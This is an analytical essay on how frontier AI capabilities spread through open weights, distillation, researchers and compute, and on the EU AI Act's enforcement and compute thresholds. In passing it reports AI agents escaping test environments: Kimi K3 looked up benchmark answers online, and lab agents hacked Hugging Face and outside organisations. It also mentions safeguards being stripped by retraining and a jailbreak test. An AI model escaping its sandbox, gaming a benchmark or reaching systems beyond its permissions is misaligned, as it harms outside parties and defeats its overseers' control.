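American labs generally keep the parameters, or weights, of their best models on private servers, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

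Copying an open model costs almost nothing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about three hours to download over a one-gigabit connection. Once someone has a copy, Moonshot cannot see how they use it, cut off their access or recall the file. They can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

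Someone with a copy of a model can run and alter it, but would have to work out much of the developer's method to build its successor. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

A developer can also keep some legal control over large commercial users. According to TechInformed, the Kimi K3 licence lets anyone use and modify the model, but certain businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with Moonshot. A cloud company that advertises the model is easy to find and sue, but the condition doesn't apply to internal use, and a group running the model privately would be hard to find and sue anyway.

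The developer's government can still intervene before publication. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued a notice, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), that requires companies to register before they export any of 40 listed technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministries also proposed to permanently ban or restrict the export of these technologies. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions would cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's largest.

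The draft nonetheless favours open release. It does not cover technology that is already public, and companies that want to publish more would get licences automatically. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two other Chinese labs, had completed registration by late October, according to a state-affiliated account quoted in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Under the draft, China could block releases, but for now it mostly intends to allow them.

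### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models were as good as closed ones, threatening to withhold a closed model would achieve nothing. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimated the gap using an index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. For each major open model, the lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well and the day the open model's weights became public.

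Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. The lag would be 52 days if counted to 23 October, when Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro through its own apps. The lag for open models grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one, and by 3 December it had reached 93 days.

The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag on release day. If a new open leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 64 + 45 = 109 days, or about three and a half months. This may explain part of the difference between Raschka's 64 days and the four months Epoch AI found on its own index.

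| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of release | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, then the best open model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average for the best open models since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |

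The difference in ability that a lag in months represents depends on how fast models improve. Mozilla estimated that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a lag of 4.4 months means that closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can. If an open model can complete a task that takes a skilled person seven hours, the best closed model can complete one that takes about twelve. If the length doubled every four months instead, the same lag would mean that closed models could complete tasks 2.1 times as long.

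The gap also depends on the test. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, scoring 65.7 per cent against 66.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 per cent. But K3.1 Pro's predecessor, K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin when British and American government institutes tested it on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported that the British institute, in an earlier analysis of other open models, had found that the gap in hacking ability narrowed during 2026.

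All these estimates count from the date a closed model was released to the public. Labs may have had the same ability months earlier in unreleased models. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One partner, the maker of the Firefox web browser, fixed more security bugs in the browser that month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. Even a short lag can be useful if defenders get the stronger model first and use the time to fix their software.

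However, the lag makes exclusion from closed models a weak penalty for most purposes. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both do tasks of up to about eight hours. A company that mainly needs such tasks done loses little if it loses access to Claude, because it can switch to an open model (*s* in the compliance test is small). A company that needs the best available model loses more.

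This route also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. In May 2026 Anthropic thought Chinese labs were starting to keep their best models proprietary. Moonshot has since published K3.1 Pro, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December, but either company could stop. Existing copies would then stay in circulation but fall further behind each month.

### Distillation

A closed model's capabilities can spread too, because each of its answers contains a little of what it has learned. In distillation, a developer collects a stronger model's (the teacher's) answers to many questions and trains another model (the student) to produce similar ones. The developer does not need the teacher's weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

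In January 2025, DeepSeek published a comparison of two ways to train the same 32-billion-parameter model. One version was trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions generated with R1, DeepSeek's much larger reasoning model. That version solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics contest. The other was trained by trial and error, without R1's solutions, and solved 47 per cent. DeepSeek owned R1, so it could copy the model's full reasoning. American companies usually show customers only the answer and perhaps a summary of the reasoning, so an outsider copying their models has less to train on.

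In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024 (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and to the use of intermediaries to get around American companies' terms of use and geographic restrictions. They also believe the Chinese government probably knew about it.

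Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice in talks with the United States in July, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). This answers the charge that distillation is improper in itself, but not the charge that companies hid who they were to get access. Distillation is not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. A Chinese company that breaks those terms has broken a contract with a foreign firm, whose main remedy is to close the account.

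Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The American agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, and an unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. These documents are good evidence that distillation is widespread, but they cannot show how good the Chinese models would have been without it.

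The volume of copied text does not settle the question either. The agencies say that the six companies extracted billions of tokens, the pieces of words that models process. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion would be less than 0.1 per cent of its training data. But developers use the answers of stronger models mostly late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model a great deal, as DeepSeek's own comparison shows. The estimates may also be biased, because American labs want protection from competitors and Chinese labs want credit for their engineering.

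If the gap between Chinese and American models widened after American companies cut off access, that would be evidence that distillation had mattered. But Washington is tightening the supply of chips at the same time, so it would be hard to tell which measure was responsible. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the two measures together could widen the gap through 2027.

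Distillation requires continuing access to a teacher model, whereas a downloaded model can be used without further access. A lab that wants to catch up with next year's best model by distilling it will need access to that model, which its provider can refuse. Labs can sometimes get around a refusal by using resellers or false accounts, and stricter checks would also inconvenience honest customers. Nobody can stop a lab from distilling an open model instead, but that teacher will be several months behind the frontier.

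Distillation may spread skills without the safeguards. A model that learns to write code from another model's answers doesn't necessarily learn when to refuse. Anthropic cites an American government test in which an early 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. The testers did not examine why, and DeepSeek may have spent less effort on safety training. Still, a rule that applies only to the original developer does not ensure that models trained on its outputs comply with it.

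### Researchers

The knowledge needed to build a model also spreads when researchers change jobs or return home. MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, produced the best-known count. It traced researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022, and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the world's AI researchers.

| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
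| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| Took their first degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Worked in China | 11% | 28% |
| Worked in the United States | 59% | 42% |

The American lead was larger among the top 2 per cent, of whom 57 per cent worked in the United States and 12 per cent in China in 2022. These figures are four years old and omit people in companies that publish little, which now include most of the leading American labs.

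The United States has kept many of the Chinese researchers it attracted. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment checked on 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. China's rising share therefore seems to come more from researchers it trained and kept than from those it persuaded to return.

DeepSeek fits that pattern. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and most of those had returned to China. An American visa ban could not have affected the first group. It might have kept the second group from learning in the United States, but it would also have kept out the people who stayed.

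American policy has both deterred and welcomed foreign talent. In May 2025 Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields. In August President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. The next month he imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, which American companies use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee applied to workers from every country, so it also raised the cost of hiring researchers whom China might want to recruit.

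China has tried to stop people who work on AI from leaving. In March 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Such limits may protect secrets, but they make it harder for researchers to learn from foreign colleagues. They may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, because they might not be able to leave again.

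The United States has shown, in one narrow field, that a state can withhold skilled people as well as chips. Its rules of October 2022 required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, and within days ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The restriction worked because China relied on a few specialists to maintain machines it could not make itself. Chinese AI labs do not depend on any similar group of Americans, and can already build models close to the frontier with people trained in China.

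A state keeps chips from a rival by refusing to sell them, but it keeps researchers from a rival by admitting them and giving them reasons to stay, because a democracy can rarely forbid someone to leave. Even if a researcher stays, colleagues who have learned from them may take the knowledge elsewhere. A club could reward countries that follow its rules with study places and jobs, but threatening to withdraw those places and jobs would drive away the people it wants to keep.

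Talent could matter less if AI models do more of the research, as Anthropic expects. Compute would then matter more, and states have been more successful at withholding compute than talent.

### What it takes to run a copy

Running a model for many users costs much more than downloading it. Suppose a company wants to serve a model of Kimi K3's size on Nvidia H200 chips. The model's weights take up 1.4 terabytes and each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the company needs at least ten chips to hold them. It also needs memory for its users' conversations, and servers usually hold eight chips, so it uses two servers. Their sixteen chips have 2,256 gigabytes of memory, which leaves 856 for conversations. If we assume that each long conversation takes up 8 gigabytes, the company can serve about 100 people at a time.

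Memory speed limits how fast users get answers. Each H200 can read 4.8 terabytes a second, so sixteen can read about 77. When many people use the model at once, the chips must read nearly all its weights to produce one more token for each person. Reading 1.4 terabytes of weights takes about 0.018 seconds, so each person gets at most about 55 tokens a second. Real systems are slower because the chips must also communicate with one another.

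| People served at once | Copies of the model | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 16 |
| 4,700 | 47 | 752 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| 7 million | 70,000 | 1.12 million |

The second row is just below the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 on renting chips to Chinese companies. The last row is about 1 per cent of the 700 million people who had used generative AI in China by June, according to a Chinese government estimate that Tao cites. Serving all 700 million with a model this large would take more compute than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Huawei will produce in 2026 (an H200 counts as one). Real demand is lower, because most people don't need a model this large and companies can save memory with smaller models and shorter conversations. But the calculation shows why a country can have an excellent model and still lack the compute to offer it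 widely.

China can meet some of this demand with its own chips. DeepSeek has published the weights of its V4-Pro model, and a widely used open-source program can run it on several Huawei systems. An analyst quoted by Tao in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, said that chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer, could already handle many of the tasks Chinese companies had wanted the H200 for. Another analyst in the article expected the gap between the best Chinese and American models to last for some time, because large training clusters cost so much. The newspaper has reason to play down the effect of American controls, so the second analyst's view is more credible than the first's.

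Limits on chips do much less to stop a small group. A criminal gang that wants to search software for weaknesses needs one copy of the model, not 1,000. Sixteen chips, at an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, cost about $1,150 a day, and no provider would find such an order unusual. Chip limits can restrict mass commercial use of an open model and the training of its successors, but they cannot keep its most dangerous abilities from a few determined users. To prevent that, the developer has to make sure the weights lack those abilities before publishing them.

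### Moonshot removes some hacking ability

Moonshot tried to do this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. During development, it noticed that the model was getting better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept general coding tasks.

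It then compared the result with a version trained without the removal. In the test, a model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had up to three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. The programs included the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most of the world's servers use.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
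|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as published | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and the published model is still good at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's model, the third in the table, is also open. By Moonshot's own figures, then, K3.1 Pro is no better on this test than what attackers could already download.

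Moonshot set itself roughly that aim. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It argued that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models also help defenders inspect old software. This standard sets no fixed limit, so Moonshot can release models that are better at hacking as closed models improve.

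Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training may be a more lasting safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because removing the refusals doesn't restore the missing knowledge. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered text about biological threats out of the training data of small models. The models then resisted extensive attempts to train the knowledge back in. Filtering is harder for hacking, because much of the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to write it well. This may be why Moonshot's removal had such a limited effect.

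Moonshot belongs to no Western club and signed no agreement to do this. It may have acted under pressure from its own government. A week before the launch, China had proposed to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI, and to restrict tools that help find vulnerabilities. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, but it may have known about the proposal in advance. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson said that officials had consulted major companies beforehand, but did not name them.

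Moonshot also faces pressure from abroad. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer before deciding against one. In August K3 drew criticism after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The British and American institutes also found that K3 helped with hacking tasks without refusing. They could test it without Moonshot's cooperation because its weights were public, so foreigners can check an open release more easily than a closed one. A company that wants foreign customers has reason to avoid a second such report. But there is no public evidence that either government asked Moonshot to remove hacking material, and the White House's complaint was about chips.

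Moonshot may also have meant what it said. These motives are hard to separate because the removal seems to have done Moonshot very little harm. K3.1 Pro still led all open models on the Artificial Analysis index in December and came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on the coding test. In the compliance test, C was small, so a modest worry about Beijing, Washington or its own reputation would have been enough to prompt the removal. Moonshot's motives would be clearer if it made a removal that lost it customers, or if it built a model good enough to overtake the closed ones, which its present standard would require it to weaken or withhold.

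Even then, a developer that removed this material would protect others only if its competitors removed it too. Users can download whichever open model is best at hacking, and on Moonshot's test that was already DeepSeek's. If all but one developer removed the material, the one still publishing an unfiltered model would have that market to itself, as the last secrecy haven did. The EU's AI Act, which treats open models differently from closed ones, can set conditions for companies that sell in Europe, but people there can copy an open model even if no company sells it to them.

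## The EU AI Act: rules as a condition of selling in a large market

The European Union controls little of the supply of frontier AI. European companies run only a few of the world's AI computing hubs, and although the Netherlands can decide who buys ASML's chipmaking machines, it has never made safety rules for AI models a condition of sale. The EU does have a market of about 450 million people, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets conditions for supplying AI to that market. Most of the developers with the heaviest duties are American or Chinese, and neither country had a vote on the law. The Act therefore tests whether a large market can bind outsiders when the lawmaker can't cut them off from a hub.

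### Who has to comply

Under *Article 2*, the Act covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a first guide, the European Commission, which enforces these rules, counts a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

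According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Offering the model through a cloud service, a programming interface or a download counts as putting it on the market. A lab in Beijing that lets Europeans download its model is therefore a provider, just like a lab that sells subscriptions in Paris. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model private may not be enough to avoid the Act. The Commission also treats a model as put on the market if its internal use is essential to a product or service for others.

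The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this description if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A thousand Nvidia H100s working at full speed would take nearly four months to perform that many. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of training compute suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, which matters because compute is only a rough guide to capability.

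| Duty | Ordinary model | Model under a free and open licence | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft | No | No | Yes |

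The risks in the last row include chemical and biological attacks, offensive hacking and loss of control, according to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. To qualify for the exemptions in the third column, a developer must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without charging for it. Kimi K3 might not qualify because Moonshot's licence requires some businesses to make a separate agreement.

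Someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its safeguards takes far less compute, so the provider's duties usually don't apply to whoever does it.

### What the Commission can do

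The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

*Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and demand access to a model, including its source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which followed in July 2026, extends this access to the weights, the computers that host the model and anything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. On paper, this access is equivalent to a bank examiner's access to loan files.

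Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and preliminary evidence of a breach.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €60 billion, the cap is €1.8 billion. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle be fined 30 per cent of its turnover.

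The cap depends on worldwide turnover, but a company that leaves Europe gives up only its European profit. If the €60 billion company makes a profit of €3 billion a year in Europe, the largest fine equals about seven months of that profit, so the company would rather pay it once than leave. If complying costs €90 million a year, that is less than the expected fine once the yearly chance of the full fine exceeds 5 per cent. A company of the same size that made a profit of only €200 million a year in Europe would need nine years to earn back the fine, and might stay out if it doubted that it could comply. Real fines may be much smaller, because the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce the amount.

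### Market size and regulatory capacity

Bach and Newman (2005) argue in *Even Giants Need a Club* that a large market gives a government influence abroad only if the government also has regulatory capacity, the ability to formulate, monitor and enforce rules. In the compliance test, market size raises L and regulatory capacity raises p.

They divide capacity into expertise, coherence (one body clearly in charge) and the legal power to punish, and multiply the three. A regulator that could impose enormous fines but had nobody able to evaluate a model would therefore have no capacity.

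Bach and Newman's evidence on securities regulation is hard to explain by market size alone. The United States began to export its rules between 1983 and 1991, even as its stock market fell from almost five times the size of Europe's main markets to less than twice their size. In 1980, 11 of the 67 countries with stock exchanges banned insider trading, and by 1998, 83 of 97 did. Bach and Newman credit the expertise and powers of the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Europe's influence grew later, although the relative size of the two markets had barely changed. In 2002 the EU required one regulator to supervise each financial conglomerate as a whole, much as the United States had required of foreign banks in 1991, and American regulators had to revise their rules to qualify. But the theory rests on two industries, securities and personal data, and it is easy to judge a regulator capable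 once it has succeeded.

By these criteria, the EU has had the power to punish AI developers since August. Its authority over general-purpose models is also coherent because the Commission alone supervises them, although it shares enforcement of the Act as a whole with member states (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

Expertise is the most doubtful of the three. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the 140 people in the Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands. The Commission has since appointed a panel of 60 outside experts, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Companies that build products on a model can also report its provider through a channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for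 downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies see the model's faults in daily use, but may hesitate to complain about a supplier they depend on.

### Who signed, and what stayed out of Europe

A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and accused the rest of "overreach". Kroet (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that Europe was heading down the wrong path. Meta must still obey the Act, but has to demonstrate compliance by other means.

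Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Signing also required little change from some companies, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their own frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, before the Act became law. The signatures show that these companies want to stay in the European market, but are weak evidence of what they would have done without the Act.

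Developers have also delayed releasing products in Europe. Google launched its Bard chatbot there in July 2023, nearly four months after the United States, because Ireland's data protection regulator had raised questions. Apple held back its AI features in 2024, citing the EU's competition rules for large digital platforms, and released them the next year. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to privacy law as a cause of delay. The Google and Apple cases show that a large company will give up months of European sales to avoid legal trouble. They are poor evidence about the AI Act, though, because they concerned other laws and came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect.

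### The first investigations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at two American labs broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the first requests under the Act had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

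On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. The investigations could slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said it was still assessing the companies' replies. A fine is some way off, because the Commission would first have to open proceedings, send its preliminary findings and give the company at least 21 days to answer.

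It is also unclear whether the Act covers the two incidents, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted in October. The Act exempts models that a developer creates and uses solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers point out that both incidents happened during tests.

The exemption for work before release does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so it does not include an agent escaping and breaking into another company's servers. The Commission has a better argument under the duty to assess systemic risks, because these include risks that arise from a model's development. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during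 internal research. The exemption is also harder to invoke if the developer already sells the model in Europe.

The duty concerns risks "at Union level", which may be why the Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. If the exemption does apply, the Act would not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, and a developer could comply fully in Europe while running unsafe tests in California.

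### A download needs no licence

A foreign bank needs approval before it can open an American branch, but under the AI Act a developer releases its model without prior approval and the Commission checks it afterwards. If the model runs on the developer's servers, a withdrawal order can still end access for European customers. But if the developer has published the weights, the order can only stop further downloads from the developer's site, not recall the copies Europeans already have.

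Such a developer may also have almost nothing to lose in Europe, because it can reach millions of users there without an office, an employee or any revenue. L in the compliance test is then close to zero. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled Italians' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights and run the model.

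The EU has more power over Chinese companies that do business there. Alibaba runs data centres in Germany and sells goods to Europeans through AliExpress, so it has revenue and property at risk. No Chinese developer was among the code's first signatories, as TechInformed noted, and none of the large ones has joined since. The Act still applies to them, but because they haven't signed, the Commission has to find out for itself whether they comply. Virkkunen did not name the companies that received the first requests, so Chinese developers may be among them.

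A developer can also try to exclude Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2 gave companies based in the EU no right to use these models, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on that company, which can be fined but may know little about how the developer trained the model.

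### One standard for the world

Companies often apply a large market's rules everywhere because maintaining two versions of a product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the rules are European. The argument fits the training and testing of frontier models well. Suppose European rules require tests that cost €20 million, and a separate European version of the model would cost €100 million. The developer saves money by running the tests and selling the same model everywhere, and users outside Europe benefit from the tests too.

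Other rules are easy to confine to Europe. A provider of a hosted model can switch off a feature for European accounts or launch later in Europe. If the tests delayed release by two months and each month of sales outside Europe brought in €500 million, the developer would release the model elsewhere first. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for documents and tests that a developer can prepare once without delaying a launch, and weakest for limits on what a model may do.

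United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) warns that developers may move to countries with laxer rules. Moving does not exempt them from the Act, which applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer trained it. The article also observes that strict rules may strengthen the companies that already lead, because large companies can afford compliance lawyers and small ones often cannot.

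### American objections

Bertuzzi reported that the Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The code was voluntary, and Meta stayed in Europe without signing it. But the promise of lighter treatment for signatories puts pressure on companies that refuse. American officials can also point out that most of the companies with the heaviest duties are American, although the same threshold of 10²⁵ operations applies to Mistral.

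The United States can answer with a hub of its own. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. He did not name the AI Act, but a large fine for OpenAI could prompt the same response. European data centres depend on American chips, so export limits could hurt European companies that had nothing to do with the breach. If the Commission fears this, p falls for American developers even when the evidence against them is strong, just as p falls for China when Washington fears losing rare earths. A Chinese developer could not count on that protection, since Washington has no reason to defend it.

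## Checking whether AI developers comply

The European Commission can now demand access to a developer's model, but it has no figure as simple to check as a bank's capital ratio. It could check the amount of compute used to train a model or how well the model predicts text. Both are easy to calculate but much harder to trust. Some developers have also let outside evaluators work inside the company.

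### Counting operations

For every token that a language model reads during training, each of its parameters takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 10¹² parameters on 2 × 10¹³ tokens takes about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. If this model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵.

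An inspector can check the developer's figure against its hardware. Chips run at perhaps 40 per cent of their full speed in a real training run, so 50,000 Nvidia H100s would take about 69 days to perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A developer that declared a tenth of that total would have to explain how it used the chips for the other two months.

Regulators like to base thresholds on compute because a developer knows how much a training run will use before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments often learn what a model can do only after training or release, when someone may already have stolen it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher,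 Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty with much lower limits, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval above 10²².

A lower threshold means more places to watch. The last column below assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of full speed.

| Threshold (operations) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 96,000 |
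| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 9,600 |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' ban | 960 |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues' approval requirement | 10 |

Belfield expected governments to raise the 10²⁶ threshold over time, so that it would still cover only a few frontier systems. Anthropic now wants governments to lower it. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects that change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company thinks it trains models more efficiently than they do. The disclosure makes Anthropic's engineers look good, but it is more believable because it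 supports a rule that would cover more of the company's own models.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute. Another user of the LessWrong forum replied that Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

Better algorithms are the main reason a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving somewhat faster than earlier work had found. If new methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, 1.3 × 10²⁵ the year after and 4.4 × 10²⁴ in the third year. It would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ after one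 year, and lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would delay this by only two years.

Distillation weakens the threshold too, because the student model's operation count leaves out the teacher's training. If the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to train its 32-billion-parameter student averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 8 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting the training of the model DeepSeek started from. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶ and below the lowest threshold in the table.

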